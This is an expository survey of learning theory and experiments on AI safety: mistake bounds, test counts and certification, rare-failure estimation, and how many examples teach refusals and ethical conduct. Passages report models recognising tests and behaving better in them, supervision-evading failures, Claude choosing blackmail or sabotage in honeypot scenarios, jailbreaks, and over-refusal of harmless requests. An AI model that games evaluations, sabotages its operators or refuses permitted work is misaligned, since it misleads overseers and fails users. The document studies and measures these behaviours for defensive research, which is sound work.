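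The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most log2 of the number of rules in it. For a network with seven billion 16-bit weights, this gives a limit of 1.12 × 10^11 mistakes. The bound doesn't restrict when those mistakes happen, so a learner can go a billion rounds without a mistake and then make one on the most important prompt.

### Whether mistake bounds make alignment unpredictable

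In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply this theory to a language model that writes a response one token at a time. They treat each possible safe response as a rule that determines which tokens belong in it, and count a mistake whenever the model departs from the safest response. They assume that the set of safe responses is finite, that the model can produce the safest one, and that users can influence the model only through its prompt.

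The smallest mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make. They argue that this also hampers attackers, and call the result "safety symmetry".

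The hardness theorem is sound but doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It rules out an efficient method that works for every class, and the safe responses of a particular model may form an easy class. The logarithm of the number of responses is also a simple upper bound on the dimension, even if a loose one.

A mistake bound describes the best learner against the worst sequence, so it doesn't predict how often an actual model will fail on certain requests. A developer who wants to know that failure rate can estimate it by testing the model, without knowing any Littlestone dimension. Attackers don't need to know the dimension either, since they can try prompts and see what works. The paper cites an automated method for finding suffixes that make models comply with harmful requests.

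Spelda and Stritecky's experiments consist of a handful of prompts. In the main one, they used a 13-token sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the "safe" response and took its length as the mistake bound. But the length of one sentence does not determine the dimension of a class, and a complete tree of depth 13 requires at least 8,192 different responses. GPT-4o reproduced the sentence when the prompt included the paper and gave a different answer when it did not, as one would expect whether or not the dimension is hard to compute.

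### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

In ordinary online learning, a learner succeeds if its average number of mistakes per round tends to zero. That standard is too weak if one mistake can be fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. With a one-in-a-million risk in each of a million rounds, that chance is 37%.

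An agent that can learn only by trying actions has no safe way to begin, because any untried action might be disastrous. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in the current situation. The agent never observes the risks themselves. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

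This relies on an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The distance can be measured between any suitable numerical descriptions of the situations.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, even if situations are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that interval is divided into 10,000 sections and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which satisfies local generalization with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds learns nothing about at least 9,000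 of the sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor always avoids it.

The agent can succeed if it also knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the opponent chooses a distribution for each situation instead of the exact situation, and no distribution is too concentrated. The algorithm has two parts:

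- It gives a weight to each candidate policy and asks the mentor at random moments, reducing the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. This limits the number of mistakes.
- It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. This limits the risk from each mistake.

The amount of help needed depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of rounds with a question falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. After a billion rounds, it is about 3% with one feature and 61% with ten. With the thousands of features that a language model uses, the bound would hardly fall. The bound on regret also falls slowly. With ten features, halving it takes about two million times as many rounds.

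Local generalization is also a strong assumption for text. Requests for advice about 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug differ by one character, yet the safe answer to one may be lethal for the other. For the assumption to hold, the numerical description has to place such requests far apart, and an attacker will look for pairs that it places close together. Plaut and colleagues show that without some such assumption, the agent might have to match the mentor in every round, which is impossible in general even with finite VC dimension and random situations.

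The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, since an agent that matches a careless mentor will be equally careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding high-stakes applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor.

In this model, an agent's actions don't affect how well it could do in later rounds, short of a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments where actions can permanently change what is possible later and the agent can't start again. The agent earns rewards as well as avoiding harm. Its total shortfall relative to the standard of comparison and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall and number of questions per round tend to zero.

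## How many tests show that a behaviour was learned

Testing a finished model takes far fewer examples than guaranteeing in advance what training will produce, because the tests have to cover only one model. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, according to the finite-class formula. Much rarer failures can still matter for safety, but ruling them out takes either an impractical number of tests or further assumptions. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them undermines all of these methods.

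### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a random prompt with probability p. The probability that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is above 3/n, this is less than e^(−3), or about 5%. After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the model fails one of the n tests, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

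Three million tests without a failure put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, which still allows a thousand failures in a billion uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to wrongly comply with one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

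The limit of 3/n holds only if the test results did not influence the choice of model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of just over 1%, and tests them all on 300 prompts. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing every prompt, so around 50 will do so by luck. To choose among the versions, the developer can treat them as a finite list of hypotheses. The formula then gives ln(1,000/0.05)/0.01, or about 990 tests per version, for the same 1% limit.

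The tests also have to be new to the model, which is hard to ensure when the training data include much of the internet. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers a model that may have trained on the test questions, and so could have memorised those answers and be wrong about everything else. The paper proves that an evaluator who sees only the model's test answers can estimate its accuracy only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the distribution. In that case, the memorised answers are also the ones users will mostly need.

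Some real distributions are concentrated on a relatively small number of common items. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 distinct words account for nearly 93% of the total, so an evaluator could test a text-to-speech system on a moderate number of words without worrying about contamination. Unusual harmful requests are not concentrated in this way. Talwar also showed that for some kinds of rule, an evaluator can do better by querying the model on fresh inputs, even without knowing the correct answers.

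### Requirements as random samples

An overall failure rate of 1% is compatible with failing every time on one important kind of prompt. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua address this with Aligned-PAC learning, a framework that they proposed in October 2026. It measures success by the share of requirements that a model meets. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, has its own loss function, its own distribution of examples and a threshold for the highest acceptable average loss. Requirements for a chatbot might include these:

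| Requirement | Loss | Examples | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help with weapons | 1 for complying, 0 for refusing | Requests for weapons in many languages | 0.01 |
| Help with chemistry homework | 1 for refusing, 0 for helping | Harmless questions about chemistry | 0.05 |
| Do not invent sources | Share of cited works that do not exist | Requests for reading lists | 0.02 |

The requirements are drawn at random from a distribution over everything people want from the model. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement. Once the model meets a requirement's threshold, further improvement on it doesn't lower this probability, so better help with homework can't make up for help with weapons. A requirement about a hazard can have a large weight even if the hazard is rare in ordinary use. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with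 a single requirement and no threshold.

A learner or tester samples both requirements and examples for each requirement, so there are two measures of how much data is needed. Proxy complexity is the number of requirements that have to be sampled, and sample complexity is the total number of examples across all of them.

### The gap between trained and untrained requirements

A developer can train a model on a list of requirements and then check whether its success extends to others. For a fixed model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which its average loss exceeds each requirement's threshold, then average these squares over the requirements. The misalignment gap is this average for the whole population of requirements minus the average for those used in training. A small gap is a good result only if the model also does well on the training requirements.

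Their simplest method estimates each average from 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² randomly chosen requirements, with 1/ε fresh examples for each. The estimated gap is then within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, keeping the error within 0.1 takes about 70,000 examples in total, and keeping it within 0.01 takes about 70 million, because the total grows as 1/ε³.

The number of tests needed is cubic because small samples introduce a bias. Suppose a model's loss on some requirement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the threshold is 0.5. The model meets the requirement exactly, but its average loss over k examples will often be above 0.5 by chance. Averages below 0.5 count as zero excess, so they don't cancel out the ones above, and the measured squared excess averages 1/(8k). Testing each requirement on more examples reduces this bias, but testing more requirements does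 not.

A second method reduces the bias with fewer examples. The tester scores many requirements on one example each and then adds a series of corrections. For each correction, the tester draws 2, 4, 8 or more examples for one requirement, scores the whole sample, and subtracts the average of the scores for its two halves. On average, this difference equals the change in the score from doubling the number of examples. Errors in the two halves largely cancel, so each doubling of the sample size reduces the bound on the correction's variance to a quarter. The method therefore needs few large samples, and the total number of examples grows only as 1/ε².

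No method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Suppose the model always meets half of all requirements and always violates the other half, and training included only the first kind. Estimating the gap to within ε then requires telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes on the order of 1/ε² flips. Each flip corresponds to a new requirement, so the tester needs that many requirements even if they learn the model's exact score on each. A similar argument gives the same lower bound for the number of examples.

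The rates match, but the constants differ greatly. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the proof of the lower bound shows that a method needs at least about 156 new requirements, while the simple method uses about 350,000. With the constants in the proofs, the second method needs fewer examples than the first only when ε is below about 0.0015.

### A certificate from 21,000 examples

A developer may only want to show that serious violations are uncommon. For this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a pass/fail test that accepts a model only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every sampled requirement. For example, the aim might be to show, with 95% confidence, that the model violates at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1.

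1. Take a requirement that the model violates by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average loss on k examples still falls within the threshold is at most e^(−2k × 0.1²). With 35 examples, this is below 1/2.
2. If the model violates more than 1% of requirements by this much, each randomly drawn requirement therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing a violation.
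3. The probability that n requirements all pass is at most e^(−0.005n), which is below 5% when n is 600.

The total is 600 × 35 = 21,000 examples. By the rule of three, 600 clean results limit the rate of detected violations to 0.5%, and doubling this to 1% allows for the half that might go undetected. A developer who finds requirements harder to write than examples can use fewer requirements with more examples for each. With 200 examples for each, 306 requirements are enough by the same argument, but the total rises to 61,200 examples.

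The certificate limits the risk of accepting a bad model, but a good model can still fail. Suppose every requirement allows an error rate of up to 10%, and the model's true error rate is 1% on each. The model still has about a one-in-five chance of failing by making four or more errors out of 35 on at least one of the 600 requirements. A model with a true error rate of exactly 10% on each requirement meets them all but is almost certain to be rejected.

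### What the framework leaves open

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for meeting all the training requirements at once. It trains a model, increases the weight of the requirements that model did badly on, then repeats with a new model. The final system picks one of these models at random for each use. The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. With 600 requirements and an effective margin of 0.1, the guarantee needs about 30,000 rounds of training, which is unrealistic for a large language model.

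It also covers only the requirements used in training. It is still an open question how many requirements a learner must train on before it will meet unseen ones. The usual counting argument for a finite class of models gives a poor answer. For a network with seven billion 16-bit weights, the agnostic formula gives about 1.6 × 10^13 requirements for an error of 0.1.

The theory also does not establish that the sampled requirements represent what people want. If a developer's list contains thousands of variations on requests for weapons and nothing about sabotage, a model can receive the certificate and still sabotage its operators. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it is testing.

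### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is a poor way to find failures that occur less than once in a million uses. *Probabilistic Methods*, another of UK AISI's lists of research problems, gives a reason to expect some of the worst failures to be this rare. A system that intends to subvert supervision may act harmfully only in the few cases where it can predict that supervision will fail.

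*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare output. One is importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the failure common and then corrects for the alteration. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the real one, a failure on it counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 10% of the samples from the altered distribution are failures of this kind, the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

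They counted it as a "failure" when a model's top prediction for the next token was a chosen target token. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random sequences of tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have estimated zero.

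Two versions of importance sampling did best. The next best method split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated these as independent, and recombined them in every possible pair, which turned n real samples into n² artificial ones. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because they don't search for failures, and a search can be infeasible even when an estimate is easy. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often that output occurs.

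*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The method that recombined activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of 10% each give a probability of 10^−9. This method was less biased, but the one that recombined activations scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily.

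### Rare answers to a single prompt

A failure can also be rare because the model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

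To estimate these probabilities from fewer samples, they altered each model's activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^−4. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

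An estimate of how likely a model is to answer one prompt harmfully is a poor guide to other prompts with the same meaning. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but for the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was 28%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. In the setting where their estimates were easiest to check, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10^−7 were typically within a factor of about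 16 of the true value. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion weights.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast failures in deployment from tests in which none occur. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

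On that scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. Suppose the highest probability is e^(−16), or about one in nine million, among 100 prompts and e^(−8), or about one in 3,000, among 1,000 prompts. Here the factor is one half, so the forecast is e^(−4), or 1.8%, for 10,000 prompts and e^(−2), or 14%, for 100,000.

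Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of requests could forecast the highest risk in a much larger one. The requests were for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and a language model wrote 100,000 for each substance. In most experiments, the target behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

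The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the highest scores must continue along a straight line and that the test set must include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the requests about a substance in the same way, while real prompts are a mixture that can include rare, very risky kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast.

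### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model responds to a prompt the same way in a test as in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use, on the same tasks. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which seems to satisfy a limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in real use.

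To find out whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be tested, an evaluator has to compare trials that look like tests with trials that look like real use. Averaging the results of all the trials does not show the difference, however many trials there are. If half the trials are of each kind, a model that misbehaves in every trial of one kind and none of the other has the same average score as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

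The more tests the model recognises, the weaker the limit that the rule of three places on its failure rate in use. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, never mistakes real use for a test, and recognises 99% of tests, regardless of their content. Only the remaining 1% provide evidence, so three million clean tests count as 30,000. The limit rises from one failure in a million uses to one in 10,000, or 100,000 failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results limits its failure rate in use. The same applies to the certificate from 21,000 examples and to forecasts based on the riskiest test prompts.

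Models may also be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in the real world, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 16% of tests of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. They also cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour. Models do not always mention their suspicions, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against treating a model's silence as evidence that it hasn't noticed a test.

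One response is to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. UK AISI collects records of real coding sessions and measures how well models can tell them from tests when asked. If a model can't tell them apart at all, it must fail at the same rate on both. But a model may distinguish them better than its answers suggest, and even a slight ability to do so matters when failures are rare. A model that recognises 1% of real prompts, and never mistakes a test for real use, could fail on that 1% and pass every test. Its failure rate in real use would then be 1%, which is 10,000 times the upper limit that three million tests without a failure appear to give.

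Checking real conversations after release avoids the problem, provided the checker can recognise a failure. If three million randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, they support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate for that traffic. However, this method can find failures only after they have happened.

Wu and Hilton suggest an approach that could work before release. An evaluator would define a distribution of inputs that gives every possible real situation at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never meet it by accident. Wu and Hilton tested probabilities only down to 10^−9, on models with at most four layers, and the relevant probabilities could be far lower.

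## Experiments on teaching wanted behaviour

Another way to find out how many examples a behaviour needs is to train copies of a model on different amounts of data and test each copy. In such experiments, a few hundred examples are enough for pretrained models to refuse most plainly harmful requests. The choice of examples matters more than their number for whether the same models still answer harmless requests that sound harmful. The choice also matters for more complex behaviour. For one Claude model, 3 million tokens of ethical advice reduced blackmail and sabotage as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test did.

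### Varying only the data

Researchers start every run from the same model with the same training settings, and change only the number or kind of examples. They give every trained model the same tests, so any difference larger than the usual variation between runs comes from the data. The result is a dose-response curve, which relates the failure rate to the number of examples. The curve shows what training produces in practice, but it is far less general than a PAC bound because it applies only to one starting model, one source of examples and one set of tests.

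Early experiments suggested that a model could learn to respond safely from a small number of examples. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a model with 65 billion weights, on the 1,000 examples that led them to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Only 13 of those examples involved toxic or malicious requests, yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. The same year, Meta's researchers trained versions of Llama 2 on about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the model became safer and stayed as helpful on ordinary prompts, but it also refused more harmless ones. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made LLaMA models substantially safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless prompts.

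### Refusals from 50 to 2,048 examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the early part of the curve in detail. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 of the 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published, then tested it on harmful requests reworked to get past refusals. They picked the safety examples at random in one set of runs, and in another used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of harm.

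| Safety examples added | Harmful responses, random examples | Harmful responses, selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 250 examples. Going from 500 to 1,000 random examples removes less than two percentage points. Selecting examples helps most with small datasets, where 150 selected examples do about as well as 200 random ones. At 1,000 examples, the difference between selected and random examples is no larger than the variation between runs.

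The curve also depends on the starting model. On a scale of harm from 0 to 4, Llama 3 scored 1.80 after training with 100 random safety examples, while Llama 3 Instruct, which had already been through safety training, scored 0.83. Llama 2 needed between 250 and 350 examples to reach that level. The training method can matter too. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports strong safety results from training on 40% of a public safety dataset with a form of reinforcement learning designed to leave general abilities intact.

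These results don't cover the other half of the task, answering harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured both halves. They used four pretrained models that had no instruction or safety training. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. They repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 harmful requests. The harmless test requests had alarming wording, such as asking how to blow up a balloon.

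They also varied the responses. A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by an explanation, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties. They trained some models on the statement alone, some on the explanation alone and some on both. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered (statement only) | Harmless requests answered (statement only) | Harmless requests answered (explanation only) | Harmless requests answered (both) |
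|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 25% | 67% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 18% | 66% | 34% |

With 256 stock refusals in its training data, the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so more examples could hardly improve its refusal rate, but they did make it refuse far more harmless requests. If half the requests were harmful and half harmless, its overall error rate would rise from about 28% to about 41% as the safety data grew eightfold.

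Models trained only on explanations did better, though more explanations did not always help. Qwen2.5 7B answered 71% of the harmless requests after 256 explanations but only 56% after 2,048. For comparison, Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the harmless requests and 7% of the harmful ones.

The low rates of harmful answers apply only to direct requests. On four prompt collections that include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), the Llama models trained on 256 safety examples gave harmful answers 20% to 25% of the time on average.

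### Learning where refusals should stop

A model that refuses requests unnecessarily has learned to refuse harmful requests but has not learned the boundary between harmful and harmless ones. This over-refusal is an ordinary learning error, though researchers often describe it as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

As with the keyword "bomb" earlier, the model may have learned a rule about words instead of harm. If every training request that contains a risky word is harmful, "refuse requests with risky words" fits the data as well as the intended rule. The two rules differ only on requests like the one about the balloon.

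Increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 adds only harmful requests, so it does not help rule out the risky-word rule. If the number of ordinary examples stayed at 1,024, the share of training requests with a safety response also rose from 20% to 67%, which may have made the model more likely to refuse any request. More data can therefore increase test error without contradicting PAC theory, which assumes that training and test requests come from the same distribution.

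Kim and Kim found direct evidence that models learn surface cues. They took 256 harmful requests containing the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and gave each a response with only an explanation. They then added a stock refusal to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% when no stock refusals were added. The share of requests it answered hardly changed for "kill", "steal" and "drug". The effect was not always limited to the chosen word. The share of harmless requests about money that were answered fell from 60% to 42% when a different word was chosen.

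The repetition itself also causes some of the refusals of harmless requests. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 65% to 45%, though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one fixed style raised the share from 40% to 55%. If all safety responses start the same way, a model can learn to produce that opening in response to a familiar cue, and the rest of the refusal follows.

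The obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests close to the boundary. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) made such requests by asking GPT-4o to remove only the harmful intent from the harmful requests in their training data. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. They compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 general instructions, using a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed.

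| Harmless training data | Ordinary chat requests refused | Maths problems refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 0% | 86% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 57% | 96% | 1% |
| 248 matched requests | 21% | 1% | 8% |

There were about 90 times fewer matched requests, but they were much more effective because nearly all of them tested the difference between the two rules. When Xue and colleagues reworded them to be less like the harmful originals, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose to 55–60%. Even with the best matched set, the model still refused 59% of an especially difficult set of harmless requests, compared with 17% before the safety training, and it answered more harmful requests than the model trained on general instructions. The measurements are approximate because they depend on a search for stock refusal phrases.

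The same error occurs with other behaviours. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, after which the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". According to the paper, each training example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask every time. If a behaviour is right in every example, the examples are consistent with always doing it. Mixing in ordinary conversations, where the behaviour would be out of place, helped with this kind of problem.

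### Restoring refusals with one example

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples can make a safety-trained model answer nearly every harmful request. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reversed this damage with a single example, a question about how to bypass system security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They trained the damaged models on this example ten times. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

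| Model | Originally | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One example was also enough after the models had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful ones. The models kept skills they had gained from other fine-tuning, such as writing database queries. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least that many.

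The single example came from a pool of 256. It was selected to bring the damaged model's responses to harmful requests back towards the original model's, so the method required a safe version to copy. However, selection was not essential. On Llama 2, examples about one specific kind of harm reduced the rate of harmful answers from 95% to between 0.6% and 16%, and three general examples reduced it to 0.3% or less.

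This experiment measures how much data a model needs to recover a behaviour, rather than to acquire it for the first time. A single refusal of a question about security checks fits "refuse everything" and "refuse questions about computer security" just as well as the intended rule. That example contains no information about poisons or fraud, so the model's ability to recognise those must have survived the harmful fine-tuning. The repaired models' behaviour also closely follows that of the original models. Mistral had the highest rate of harmful answers both before the harmful fine-tuning and after the repair, as one would expect if the example restored each model's earlier behaviour.

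Zhang and colleagues found further evidence in how training changes the weights. In each weight matrix, about 20 directions accounted for most of the change from one safety example. The number is small partly because a single example can't produce more directions than it has tokens. The overlap between examples is more informative. The directions from one example overlapped by 75% to 94% with those from all 256 candidates together. Different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way, which is why training on one can replace training on many.

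The main tests covered harmful requests and general abilities, but not harmless requests with alarming wording. A model that relearned to refuse harmful requests could therefore have become more cautious than it was originally without these tests detecting it.

A researcher could measure first acquisition by training a pretrained model that has never had safety training on the same example. Kim and Kim did something similar without changing any weights, by prompting pretrained models with a general instruction to avoid harmful content and five worked examples, three of which dealt with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B then answered no more than 6% of harmful requests. When the three examples contained only explanations, it also answered 83% of harmless requests, more than after any of the fine-tuning on explanations in the earlier table. A pretrained model can evidently already make much of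 the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so even the experiments with 256 examples partly measure recovery.

### Training close to the test and far from it

A model can refuse a request in a single decision, but to avoid sabotaging its operator it must behave well throughout a long task, even if nobody mentions sabotage. Anthropic tests this with fictional scenarios called honeypots, in which the model works as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

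The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated the transcripts, and the researchers kept about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then improved the responses to the same kind of scenario by adding instructions to the prompt while generating the data, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training.

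| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, bait not taken | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant behaved correctly in every transcript behind the 15% figure, so correct actions alone taught the model little. In the better transcripts, the assistant discussed why the unethical option was wrong instead of ignoring it, as it often had before. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

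One explanation is that an action on its own fits many rules. An assistant that doesn't sabotage a rival system may object to sabotage, be busy with another task or expect the plan to fail. A response that gives the reason rules out most of these alternatives. Kim and Kim's results on refusals fit this account. With 256 examples, Llama answered 75% of harmless requests when the explanations named the requested action and its dangers, and 63% when they referred only to "such a request".

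The advice data looked very different from the tests. A user described a dilemma, and the assistant gave advice but did not have to act. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asked whether automated defences should be allowed to act with less human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios, a 28-fold reduction in data.

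Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite its draft responses when producing the data. Claude reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and revised the response to follow that text more closely. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly better than with no additional training, instead of about 1%. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

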